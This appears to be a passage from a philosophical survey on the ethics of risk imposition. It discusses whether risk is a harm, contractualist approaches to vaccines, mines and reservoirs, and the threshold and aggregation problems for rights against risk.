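Finkelstein and Placani reply that when the harm occurs, it absorbs the harm of the risk. Placani compares the risk to a seed and the later injury to the plant that grows from it. On this view, both people suffer 100 units of harm in total. Bowen objects that the same shock would then have harmed them unequally. The risk had already done 50 units of harm to the first person and 25 to the second, so the shock would have added 50 units for the first and 75 for the second. He thinks this is even less plausible than unequal totals.

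A defender could accept the unequal totals on the ground that Threatener treated the first person worse. But that is a claim about how seriously Threatener wronged each person, which Bowen does not dispute. The totals are a problem only for the claim that Threatener harmed one person more than the other.

### Deriving the wrong of risking from the wrong of harming

Bowen takes it for granted throughout that what Shooter did matters morally, and infers that the reason must be something other than harm. Rowe also accepts that imposing a risk can wrong someone, although he thinks the wrong is less serious because the risk is not itself a harm.

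Bowen sketches two replacements. One makes rights depend on evidence. On Shooter's evidence, Target had a one-in-six chance of dying and nothing to gain, so pulling the trigger was wrong relative to that evidence. The other appeals to safety. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is unsafe even if it stays there, because it could easily have fallen. Bowen suggests that people have a right that others not make their wellbeing precarious in this way. Target has a right against Shooter's game if, in some situation close to the actual one, the game would leave her much worse off. This condition is met because the bullet could easily have been in the chamber Shooter fired.

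The safety version is attractive because it depends on Target's wellbeing and not on Shooter's beliefs. But a situation's closeness is not the same as its probability. If the revolver had a million chambers instead of six, the situation in which it fires would still differ from the actual one only in where the cylinder stopped, so it seems it would be about as close. And if the revolver rusted solid years ago, there may be no close situation in which it fires. Target would then have no right against Shooter's pulling the trigger, even if Shooter was sure that the gun worked.

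Tom Parr and Adam Slavny offer a more direct explanation, that risking a killing is wrong because killing is wrong. They hold that when it is wrong to risk doing something, it is wrong because the risk makes the facts that would make doing it wrong more probable. If Shooter killed Target, she would violate Target's right to life and prevent everything Target planned to do. On their view, pulling the trigger is wrong because it makes these results more probable.

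This account explains why worse harms make for worse risks. Suppose Shooter plays once with a paintball and once with a bullet, each time at odds of one in six. The game with the bullet is far worse, obviously because killing someone is far worse than bruising her. A theorist of dignity or domination can agree, but only by appealing to how bad death is, which could explain the difference without dignity or domination. If we measure probability by the agent's evidence, the account also covers Beth's blank. She acted wrongly because, on her evidence, she might have killed Adam, and her act would have been less serious if she had thought she might only bruise him.

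Thomson would object that nobody was killed, so there was no killing whose wrongness could explain anything. Another version of the account avoids this objection by appealing to the general fact that killing is wrong, which holds whether or not anyone is killed on a particular night. This version also accounts better for intentions. A murderer's aim may be part of what makes murder wrong. Someone who attempts murder and misses already had that aim, so it would be odd to say that he only made it more probable. But the general fact is the same for a one-in-six risk as for a one-in-a-million risk, so it cannot explain why the first is worse. A complete account seems to need probabilities as well.

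So far this explains why Shooter acted wrongly, but not whether Shooter wronged Target, since an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Killing Target would be wrong largely because she has a right not to be killed. If the reason not to risk killing her comes from the same right, then the duty not to risk it is also owed to her. Stephen Perry's account of the underlying interest has the same structure. According to Placani, Perry distinguishes core interests, such as the interest in not being injured, from the second-order interests they give rise to, such as the interest in not being put at risk of injury. He holds that setting back a second-order interest is not a harm, though it may be a wrong.

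Hurd's regress from playing Russian roulette back to buying the revolver is not a serious problem for this view, because each earlier act is less likely to lead to a killing, and the reason against it is therefore weaker.

### A proposal for negligence without damage

In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Ronen Perry (2022) propose that the law adopt a version of the ex ante view. They begin with Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose railway employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. He showed no sign of illness, but he sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical monitoring. The US Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997. Adar and Perry add that he could not have obtained an injunction to stop the exposure either, because negligence requires harm. In 2008 the Oregon Supreme Court likewise rejected a smoker's claim against a tobacco company over her increased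 risk of lung cancer.

Courts that want to help people like Buckley usually look for a harm that has already occurred. They may award damages for the distress that a risk caused, or treat the risk as a harm in its own right, as Finkelstein does. Adar and Perry think both approaches avoid the real issue. They propose letting people sue over any foreseeable and unreasonable risk without having to prove damage.

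They give three arguments. The first is that the present law is incoherent, because a careless person breaches a duty he owes to the claimant, yet she has no claim unless she is hurt. The second is that exposing someone to an unreasonable risk wrongs her whatever happens next, so it is unfair that all she can do is hope she isn't hurt. The third is that it is inefficient to wait for injuries and rely on the resulting payments to deter other people, when a court could act against the dangerous conduct directly.

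The argument from incoherence is the least secure. It depends on reading the duty of care as a duty not to endanger people, but an actualist can read it as a duty not to *injure* them through carelessness, which nobody breaches until an injury occurs. The argument from fairness relies on the moral claim in dispute, so it will persuade only those who already think Buckley's employer wronged him.

The proposal still helps show what a legal right against risk would involve. It covers only unreasonable risks, so it is much narrower than the Risk Thesis, and a careful driver would not be liable to the people he passes. Possible remedies include injunctions, nominal or punitive damages, and making defendants give up their profits. An injunction would have suited Buckley best, since it could have ended the exposure while he was still working there. One can accept a moral right against risk without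 accepting the whole scheme. Under McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule, for example, people have the right but normally receive money only if they are harmed.

### The most defensible version and its costs

The best case for a right that exists before any harm occurs combines the Risk Thesis with the explanation that risking harm is wrong because harming is wrong. This view doesn't require a hidden injury to the person put at risk, so the objections from Rowe and Bowen do not affect it. The right protects people who are asleep or in a coma, and it applies to the careless driver as well as the deliberate gunman. The view is also compatible with a separate right against harm, which gives the pedestrian who died a complaint that the one who escaped does not have.

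On the actualist's view, people owe it to Target herself to follow the norm against running too great a risk of violating her rights, because the norm exists to protect her right not to be killed. She is therefore the obvious person to complain when Shooter ignores it. A painting in a museum, by contrast, has no rights from which such a complaint could derive.

One problem is that the right depends on what other people know. An onlooker who saw Beth load the blank could truthfully tell Adam that he was in no danger, and Beth would still be infringing his right. A defender can reply that rights are meant to guide how others treat Adam, and that people can act only on the evidence they have. But many people think a right protects its holder from something that happens to him, and this version of the right can be infringed without anything happening to Adam.

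Another problem, which Thomson noticed, is the number of infringements this view implies. The paralysis problem returns unless slight infringements, such as a driver's against everyone he passes, are very easy to justify. McCarthy accepts this, and even suspects that people would take the small risks they impose on many others more seriously if they thought of them as infringements. But his theory largely leaves to intuition how much good is enough to justify a risk, and whether the benefit has to go to the people who bear the risk.

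## The contractualist view that risks must be justifiable to each person

Contractualists would settle the questions that McCarthy leaves to intuition by asking what one could justify to each person affected by a risk. The best-known version of contractualism comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In outline, it holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry.

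Contractualists test a principle, such as one permitting a certain kind of risky act, by comparing the objections people could make to living under it with those they could make to the alternatives. Scanlon's Greater Burden Principle governs this comparison. It holds that it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it places on you if every alternative would place a much greater burden on someone else. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) treats the Greater Burden Principle as essential to contractualism.

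On the contractualist view, people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a large one. Simons (2008), in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*, discusses a case that Gregory Keating adapted from Scanlon. During a live World Cup broadcast, a piece of equipment falls on a technician, and the only way to save his life is to interrupt the broadcast for thirty minutes. Contractualists would interrupt it because no single viewer loses anything comparable to a life, even though the combined disappointment of a billion viewers might outweigh his death.

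The technician will certainly die if nobody helps him, but most risky acts harm nobody, or harm someone whom nobody could have identified beforehand. A contractualist therefore has to decide whether a person objects to the risk she bears beforehand or to the harm that someone will suffer.

### Objecting to the harm

Scanlon originally based people's objections to a principle on the harm itself, a view called ex post contractualism, which compares principles by how people's lives turn out under them. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes his early argument for this. Scanlon thought that if a principle made a few people's lives terrible, those people, whom he called the Losers, could reasonably object to it if nobody would fare nearly as badly under some alternative. They could do so even though a self-interested person with an equal chance of being anyone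 might choose that principle.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau supports the same conclusion with a case that Suikkanen discusses. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. If each labourer has to discount the injury by his 1% chance of suffering it, his complaint is only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau replies that you already know someone will suffer the full injury, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to take his complaint less seriously.

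Scanlon had another reason for refusing to discount people's objections by how unlikely they were to be harmed. Suppose a society chose a tiny minority at random and forced them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, almost everyone could expect to gain, because the research would probably help them and they would probably not be chosen. If people could object only to their prospects before the draw, it seems that nobody could reject the scheme.

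But ordinary useful activities are very hard to justify if harms are not discounted for being unlikely. Fried asks how many people would volunteer to die so that others could avoid chicken pox or have a new bridge. If the eventual victim may object as someone who knows she will die, she can reject almost any principle that permits building bridges.

Following ex post contractualism can be bad even for the people at risk, as in Johann Frick's vaccine case, which Suikkanen also discusses. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and leaves the rest unharmed, so about 1,000 children will die if they all receive it. Since death is worse than a paralysed leg, ex post contractualism seems to require Vaccine 1, although a parent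 who cared only about her own child would choose Vaccine 2.

### Objecting to the risk

Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, Aaron James and Rahul Kumar, hold that people can object to a principle only because of the prospects it gives them. They multiply each burden a person might suffer by its probability, add up the results, and compare her total with other people's totals one at a time. Scanlon came to accept this approach in 2013. It supports choosing Vaccine 2, because a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is a smaller burden for each child than certain paralysis.

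Frick answers Reibetanz Moreau by imagining a child, Clara, who must choose between the two vaccines for herself alone. Taking Vaccine 2 would be sensible, and she would have no complaint about the choice if she were unlucky. Frick sees no reason why one of the million children should have a complaint that Clara lacks. The ex post contractualist can reply that among a million children, someone was bound to die. But Frick thinks this reply depends on what would have happened to *other* children if this child had been spared, and contractualists do not let people object on behalf of others.

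This reply works well for the vaccine, where each child takes the risk for her own benefit, but less well for the mine. No labourer gains anything when you stay in bed, so none of them resembles Clara.

Frick proposes a decomposition test to rule out the medical experiments. A scheme with several stages is acceptable only if the people carrying out each stage could justify their actions to everyone at that time. The draw might pass, but once the experimenters know whom they are about to hurt, they can no longer tell her that she will probably benefit. Vaccine 2 passes because each injection is still a good bet for the child who receives it.

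The decomposition test doesn't help with statistical victims, people who will predictably die although nobody can say who they will be. In another of Frick's cases, a miner called Gareth will almost certainly die in a collapsed shaft unless his employer spends all its available funds on a rescue. The same money would pay for safety work that cuts the risk of death for each of 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. If death counts as 600 units, as it did for McCarthy, Gareth's complaint is worth nearly 600 and each other miner's is worth 12, so ex ante contractualism favours the rescue.

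Now suppose there are a million other miners. The safety work would save about 20,000 lives, but the strongest complaint against the rescue is still 12 units. Frick accepts that ex ante contractualism therefore favours the rescue, and concludes that justifiability to each person is only one of the things that make an act right. The wellbeing of the 20,000 also counts, and here it counts for more. This verdict is sensible, but Frick reaches it only by letting the number of lives saved matter outside the contractualist part of his theory.

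Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that ex ante contractualism has consequences most contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge ex post instead. Richard Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation, as many people think they should. If someone's complaint was tiny when others imposed the risk, it is hard to see how it could support a large payment later.

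In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Bastian Steuwer suggests a compromise that discounts complaints by objective risk rather than by what people know. In the mine case, if one labourer is already on course to hit the mine, his complaint would keep almost its full strength. The children's complaints about Vaccine 2 would still be weak if their reactions are truly a matter of chance. But objective chance is still hard to define, and the compromise would require people to act on probabilities they may have no way of knowing.

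### Suikkanen's combined view

Suikkanen keeps the ex post perspective but adds a ground for objecting. Looking back on their lives, people may object at full strength to the harms they suffered, and also to the risks that others imposed on them. In his example of Russian roulette, the victim can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and can also object to being shot if it does.

Suikkanen's view serves Target better than ordinary ex post contractualism does, because it gives her an objection of her own. An ordinary ex post contractualist can say that some of the people covered by a principle permitting such games would be killed, and that those people could reject it. But Target is not killed, so she cannot raise that objection on her own behalf.

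He applies the same idea to the vaccines. A child who receives Vaccine 1 can object to her paralysed leg and to having been certain to suffer it, while a child who dies from Vaccine 2 can object to her death and to having faced a small risk of it. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger total complaint, and Vaccine 2 is the right choice.

It is doubtful that complaints about risk could be that strong. Suppose a paralysed leg counts as 60 units and death as 600, and a complaint about risk equals the harm times its probability times some weight, *k*. The two totals are:

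Vaccine 1: 60 + 60*k*

Vaccine 2: 600 + 0.6*k*

The total for Vaccine 1 is larger only if the weight *k* is more than about 9. But with that weight, a one-in-six risk of death supports a complaint of more than 900 units, so surviving a game of Russian roulette would give someone a stronger complaint than death itself does. Suikkanen says that one might think the complaint about risk is *much weaker*. He could avoid the result by using a different formula, or by treating death as only a few times worse than a paralysed leg. He doesn't commit to particular weights, but argues that some version of his view will match whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. That protects the view from counterexamples, but one has to know the right verdict before choosing the version.

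He also uses the view to explain why the employer should rescue Gareth when there are 100 other miners but not when there are a million. Gareth can object that he could not rely on others for help, and this objection is enough to decide the smaller case. In the larger case, a principle that always favoured rescue would expose everyone to serious risks throughout their lives. But each miner's risk changes by the same two percentage points in both cases, so the explanation depends on how often a principle would apply over a lifetime, not on the number of miners.

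### One expected death, spread in two ways

In all these cases, someone is certain or nearly certain to be harmed. The views differ more clearly when there may be no victim.

Suppose a town of a million people is considering two ways to improve its water, each worth 0.01 units to every resident. One is an additive that gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. The other is a new reservoir with a one-in-a-million chance of a fault that would poison everyone. The reservoir creates a correlated risk, meaning that either everyone exposed is harmed or no one is.

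With the additive, the chance of at least one death is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

where e is about 2.718.

| | Additive | Reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Each resident's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 37% | 99.9999% |
| Chance that exactly one person dies | about 37% | 0 |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically 0 | 0.0001% |

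Ex ante contractualism treats the two options alike. Each resident has the same prospects under both, a gain of 0.01 units against an expected loss of 0.0006 units, so nobody has a reason to reject either.

Ex post contractualists have to decide how to weigh a complaint that perhaps nobody will ever be able to make. If they count it in full whenever a death is possible, they have to forbid both the additive and the reservoir, along with almost everything else. It would be more sensible to discount the complaint by the chance that *anyone* will have it. The complaint against the additive is then 0.63 × 600, or about 379 units, while the complaint against the reservoir is 0.0006 units. Ex post contractualists who reason this way must forbid the additive and permit the reservoir. The reservoir might kill a million people at once, but this does not strengthen the complaint against it, because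 contractualists do not add different people's complaints together.

This comparison considers each project separately, but contractualists judge general principles. If a principle permitted a million projects like the reservoir, the chance of at least one disaster would also be about 63%, and anyone could reject the principle however she judged it. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many projects the principle covers.

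Suikkanen's addition does not distinguish between the two options, because everyone faces the same one-in-a-million risk under both. Any difference between them has to come from the ex post part of his view.

Many people would rank them the other way round, accepting a likely single death before any chance of losing the whole town. Expected utility does not support this preference either if it counts all deaths equally. A contractualist might say that someone who dies along with everyone she knows has a slightly stronger complaint, because nobody is left to look after her children or finish her work. But the main objection to losing a town does not seem to be any one resident's complaint. Scanlon accepts that what people owe each other is not the whole of morality, so he could count the loss of the town as a further reason against the reservoir, though one from outside contractualism.

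### Fried's challenge

James describes a dilemma for contractualists in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). If they judge by actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, but if they judge by expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis. The legal scholar Barbara Fried thinks every plausible theory of useful but risky conduct has to add up costs and benefits across people.

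*The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (Fried, 2012) argues that imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct, seen at different times. For example, driving to work and hitting a cyclist on the way are the same conduct, seen before and after the collision. But we have to decide which acts to permit before we know their outcomes. At that point, almost every act is harmful if risking harm counts as harming, and none is if only completed harm counts. Either way, on this argument, harm cannot separate the acts we should permit from those we should forbid.

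Theorists usually add that the person must have been at fault, or must have failed to take reasonable precautions. Fried replies that these theorists explain what is reasonable by weighing the expected harm against the activity's benefits, as a cost-benefit analyst would. She makes this complaint about Scanlon, who relied on reasonable precautions to permit socially useful activities.

In one of her examples, a regulator approves an AIDS vaccine that saves thousands of lives in its first year and kills one person. A court then finds that the company selling it had a duty not to injure anyone. If the ruling means that the company must compensate the family, it doesn't conflict with the regulator's decision. If it means that the company should not have sold the vaccine, then presumably the company should stop selling it now, and thousands of people will die.

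Fried's argument works against anyone who uses actual harm to decide which acts to permit. It is much weaker against an actualist who uses the right against harm only to determine who has a complaint afterwards. Ex ante contractualists can accept that risking and harming are the same conduct, because they already judge conduct before its outcome is known. But they deny that they must therefore add up expected harms across people.

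Simons describes how contractualists can add up risks and benefits within one person's life but never across lives. For example, a bus driver carries a full load on Monday and one passenger on Tuesday. Cost-benefit analysis seems to permit her to drive faster on Tuesday, because a crash would hurt fewer people. If she has to justify her driving to each passenger, she owes the lone passenger the same care. Oberdiek similarly argues that people in single-family homes should be as safe as people in high-rises.

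When everyone shares the risks and benefits evenly, as with the town's additive, ex ante contractualism and cost-benefit analysis generally agree, as Fried predicts. They can disagree when some people bear the risks and others get the benefits. Suppose a factory exposes one neighbour to a 1% risk of death, which counts as a burden of 6 units, and saves each of a million customers 0.001 units of inconvenience. The total benefit is 1,000 units, so a simple cost-benefit analysis approves the factory. Under ex ante contractualism, the neighbour can reject it, because her burden is much larger than the burden any single customer would bear without the factory.

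Ex ante contractualism can also permit risks that cost-benefit analysis forbids. Suppose a man gets 1 unit of fun from setting off a rocket that exposes each of a million strangers to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Cost-benefit analysis compares his 1 unit with the strangers' total expected loss of 600 units and forbids the launch. Ex ante contractualism compares his 1 unit with each stranger's expected loss of 0.0006 units and permits it, even though the expected number of deaths is one.

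The contractualist's best reply is that a principle has to apply to everyone. If all million people set off rockets, each of them would face about a 63% chance of being killed, and they would all reject the principle. But if only ten people ever wanted to set off rockets, each resident's total burden would be 0.006 units. The principle would then stand, even though the expected result of those ten people's fun would be ten deaths.

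Ex post contractualists can forbid the rockets, since whoever dies can object to losing her life for someone's amusement. But they have trouble permitting useful activities that also kill some people. Sune Holm argues in *The Luckless and the Doomed* that the ex post view is still viable despite this problem. According to Suikkanen, Holm and James point out that useful activities save lives too. If a country banned road traffic, for instance, some people would die because no ambulance reached them, and their complaint would be as strong as that of someone killed by a car.

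This argument is a good defence of ambulances, but it doesn't justify driving fast for convenience. Simons cites Alastair Norcross's observation that most people see no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour, although it would predictably save lives. Ex post contractualists may have to say that most people are wrong about this. When complaints are equally strong, Scanlon himself breaks the tie by choosing the principle that leaves fewer people with that complaint, so the number of people affected does matter in those cases.

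Fried grants that contractualists can offer a distinctive justification for schemes sensitive to how risks are distributed. She still calls such schemes aggregative, because she applies the term to any method that adds up expected gains and losses across people, even one that gives extra weight to those who do badly. The neighbour's objection to the factory does not fit that description, since it does not require adding one person's losses to another's. Fried has therefore not shown that *only* cost-benefit weighing can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

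She has a stronger case that comparing people one at a time is not enough. In a later chapter, *Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, she argues that ex ante contractualism has problems that limit it to a small set of stylised cases. The rockets and the million miners support her, because a plausible verdict in either case depends on how many people will die. Contractualism works better as a limit on cost-benefit analysis than as a replacement for it. Each person could reject a serious risk imposed on them for the sake of much smaller individual benefits to others, and expected deaths would help decide among the remaining options. This would forbid the factory and the rockets and permit Vaccine 2, though it leaves open how large a risk must be for one person's objection to rule it out.

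## How large a risk must be before it violates a right

Smith puts the chance that making a slice of toast leads to a fatal fire at around one in billions. On the Risk Thesis, anyone who makes toast still infringes her neighbours' rights, because the fire could kill them. If rights are also absolute, she may not make toast, drive or light a stove, a result known as the paralysis problem.

According to Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, an outline of a research project, Nozick was the first to discuss risk within a theory of rights. He treated rights as absolute and the right against a risk as equal in strength to the right against the harm itself. On those assumptions, imposing a one-in-a-billion chance of death on someone is as strictly forbidden as killing her. Nozick considered banning all risky acts, or allowing them if people paid for any harm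 they caused, but neither solution was entirely satisfactory. Peter Railton, writing about pollution and natural property rights, also objected that a right not to be put at risk threatens to paralyse action.

Dennis McKerlie objected instead that, because rights belong to individuals, a theory of rights seems to recommend spreading a danger over many people until none of them faces enough of it to have a claim. He thought that only rights held by groups could prevent this, but such rights don't fit the individualism of these theories. The two objections are hard to answer together because a theory that avoids paralysis by ignoring small risks may permit a large danger that someone has divided into small ones.

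### A threshold for risk

Under the High-Risk Thesis, people have a right only against risks above some threshold. This seems to correctly separate making toast, which falls below the threshold, from Russian roulette, which falls above it, but a roulette player can easily reduce the risk to below the threshold.

The High-Risk Thesis holds that imposing a risk on someone infringes their right only if the risk is high enough. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and Shooter plays Russian roulette on Target for amusement, using a gun picked at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. When she pulls the trigger, Target's risk of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, so Shooter infringes no right under the thesis. Her amusement still could not justify the game, and Smith thinks a bystander would be permitted to use force to stop her, perhaps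 even extreme force.

Nozick suggested that driving, mining and running trains differ from roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Smith finds this unpromising, because making toast would be nothing like playing roulette on a neighbour even if hardly anyone owned a toaster. And if a town made low-risk roulette a treasured custom, like the ritual in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", the game would hardly be more acceptable.

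Smith takes a second counterexample from McCarthy. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. With the threshold at one in 500,000, using the pond infringes a right and using the river does not, so the river looks like the better choice. But if the risks are independent, the chance that using the river harms somebody is about 63%, which illustrates McKerlie's complaint.

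On a refined version of the High-Risk Thesis, even a high risk can be justified if the person at risk consents, the act prevents a disaster, or the risk is reciprocal. These exceptions are sensible. A surgeon, for example, may run a 5% risk of killing a patient who has agreed to the operation. But the exceptions only explain when someone may infringe the right. They don't solve the problem with the 100,000 revolvers and the river, which is that the thesis implies nobody's right is at stake in those cases.

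### When permitted risks add up

Thresholds are also unstable when people act more than once. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and someone performs 100 independent acts, each of which has a 0.9% chance of injuring the same person. Every act passes. The chance that at least one of them injures her is

1 − (1 − 0.009)^100 ≈ 0.60

so she faces a 60% chance of injury from acts that never infringed her right. Two of the acts are already enough to take her total risk to about 1.8%.

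Treating the whole series as a single act and applying the threshold to that requires deciding what counts as a series. If it is a day's work, a contractor can keep a dangerous job under the threshold by spreading it over several months. A careful driver may exceed the threshold if the series is a lifetime's driving. A company that releases many AI systems, each posing a small risk, would face the same difficulty.

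Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this kind of instability to argue against absolute constraints. In their case, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a rescuer can save them only by shooting him. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, but permissible to kill someone who is trying to murder ten others. The rescuer can't be sure whether the skier is acting on purpose. If she must be certain of his guilt, she can never shoot. If the constraint applies only when she is certain of his innocence, it will almost never apply. So it is natural to set a threshold and let her shoot if she is at least 95% confident that he is guilty.

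Now suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten ten people, and the rescuer is 96% confident of each one's guilt. The constraint allows her to shoot either skier when each case is considered separately. But if the two cases are independent, her confidence that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, which is below the threshold, so the constraint forbids shooting both.

It is sometimes reasonable to permit each of two acts but not both. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives the example of a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but that explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire changes the effect of cutting the other. The skiers case is different because each shot has the same effects whether or not the rescuer fires the other.

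Huemer notes that many absolutists would allow the rescuer to shoot a skier who endangers people by accident, so he prefers the example of criminal trials. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But if courts may convict on anything less than certainty, over millions of trials they are almost sure to punish some innocent people, however cautious they are in each one.

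An absolutist could reply that whether an act is permissible depends on the risks its agent has already taken. Huemer points out that one jury might then need to be only 95% sure of a defendant's guilt, while a jury that had earlier convicted somebody with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure. Jurors on the same case might even need different standards, depending on the trials they had served on before.

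Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) give a better reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*. They argue that a threshold avoids this dilemma if the constraint rests on what each individual can object to. The first skier can object only if the chance that *he* is innocent is more than 5%. That chance is 4%, and shooting the second skier doesn't change it. The same is true of the second skier. Since neither can object to his own death, nobody can object to the pair of shots.

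This reply suits a theory of rights because a right belongs to a particular person, and no single person bears the combined 8% chance that somebody is innocent. It doesn't help with the 100 acts, though, since they all endanger the same victim.

It also makes McKerlie's complaint more serious. Huemer imagines a rule against exposing any individual to more than a 10% risk of a rights violation, and a soldier in a just war who can end it in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can fire a missile that destroys one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and kills a million innocent people. The rule forbids the shot but permits the missile if ending the war does enough good, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of dying. Like Frick's case of the million miners, this suggests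 that individual objections are not all that makes an act wrong.

### Multiplying wrongs by their probability

Huemer concludes that no moral reason has infinite weight. If the reason against an act that is certain to violate a constraint has weight *W*, then the reason against an act with probability *p* of violating it has weight *p* × *W*. A large enough benefit can outweigh either reason. This removes the puzzle about the skiers, because if the benefit of each shot outweighs the reason against it, the combined benefit of both shots outweighs the combined reasons against them.

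According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018), the philosopher Seth Lazar also gives finite values to the verdicts of duty-based morality and weights them by probability. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what was distinctive about such theories. That is probably too harsh, because a theory can give a constraint a high finite weight and still forbid killing someone merely to save two others. But on Lazar's approach, as on Huemer's, a good enough result would justify any risk to anyone.

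Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to multiplying a harm by its probability. He thinks duty-based rules apply to kinds of intentional act, and that risk changes which kind of act someone performs. Multiplying makes sense if morality is about producing as much of some value as possible, since an act is then like an investment with an expected return.

Tenenbaum imagines a truck driver who can take a short cut across farmland, where he would not see children running about. The driver may not cross if children often play there, especially during the school holidays, when more of them are outside. During the September harvest, the farms strictly keep children out. If the driver is then carrying food to a town suffering from famine, Tenenbaum thinks he is plausibly required to cross. A defender of multiplication would say that the famine outweighs the wrong of killing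 a child once that wrong is discounted by its low probability. Tenenbaum would say that driving over an apparently empty field is a different act from driving over one where children play.

On this approach, one could say that the rescuer twice performs the same kind of act, killing someone who is very probably a murderer, and that repeating a permissible kind of act doesn't make it a forbidden kind. This answers the puzzle, but we still have to decide how likely it must be that children are in the field before crossing it becomes the forbidden kind of act. Tenenbaum accepts that whether an act is permissible can depend on a probability when everything else is equal. So classifying acts still seems to require probability thresholds.

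Tarsney keeps the threshold and tries to explain where it comes from. It seems arbitrary to allow a 27% chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbid a 28% chance. In his example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Tarsney assumes that keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure, and that breaking one ranks below any boredom. He then applies the principle of stochastic dominance, under which one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level.

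If there is a 50% chance that he promised, painting has a 50% chance of the best result, a kept promise, and otherwise gives him a dull afternoon. The game has a 50% chance of a pleasant afternoon and otherwise breaks the promise. For each of these results, painting is at least as likely as the game to bring one that is as good or better, so he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised is lower than 50%, the game is more likely to bring at least a pleasant afternoon, and the principle no longer rules out the game.

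This is a reason to set the threshold at one half, at least in the simplest cases, but that threshold is far too high for risks to other people. On its own, the principle would not forbid Shooter's ordinary game with one bullet in six chambers.

### Slight infringements and compensation

McCarthy's Risk Thesis needs no threshold, because slight infringements are easy to justify. It gives a better result in the chemical case, since using the river involves a million infringements and using the pond involves only one.

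Smith takes his first objection from Fei Song. If even small risks infringe rights but can be justified by their benefits, rights become too easy to outweigh. The only benefit of toasting bread is usually a small pleasure, so if toasting infringes a neighbour's right but is still permissible, the infringement must be even more trivial than that pleasure. Someone can accept that a dying man may take a stranger's medicine and still deny that the pleasure of eating toast could ever outweigh a right.

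The second objection is to McCarthy's claim that roulette is worse than an equally risky drive because the player intends the risk. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He has no wish to endanger anyone and only wants toast, as he did when his toaster worked. Smith thinks that playing for toast would be hardly any better than playing for the sake of the risk, and this seems right. The example also counts against Sune Holm's variant, which depends on whether the risk is among a person's reasons for acting.

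Under McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule, the woman making toast owes her neighbours money only if harm occurs. This is like offering to pay for a lottery ticket only if it wins. Neighbours whose homes don't burn down receive nothing, even though they faced the same danger as those whose homes do.

McCarthy replies that they had the benefit of a guarantee, but a guarantee is worth little if the person giving it can't pay, and hardly anyone could pay for a burnt-down apartment block. Paralysis could then return, because the woman would have to buy insurance before making breakfast, or rely on a public scheme that covers everyone. Requiring insurance isn't absurd, since many countries already require it of drivers.

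But no insurance covers the worst cases. If the reservoir with the one-in-a-million fault poisoned its whole town, the operator could not come close to paying what it owed. The Natural Lottery Rule therefore works best for small losses of property and protects least against the largest harms.

### Exchanging risks

As Steigleder (2012) describes it in *Risk and Rights*, Sven Ove Hansson's proposal is that people do each other no injustice if the different risks they impose on one another amount to the same potential for harm. Drivers, for example, all endanger one another in the same way, as do neighbours who risk starting a fire when they make toast. The proposal doesn't need a threshold for how large a risk can be, because it compares the risks people impose on each other.

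When people impose risks on each other, the exchange has to give each of them something worth having, as a general permission to drive gives most people. It isn't enough for the risks to balance. If two housemates secretly played Russian roulette on each other every night, the risks would balance perfectly, but each would still have a strong complaint.

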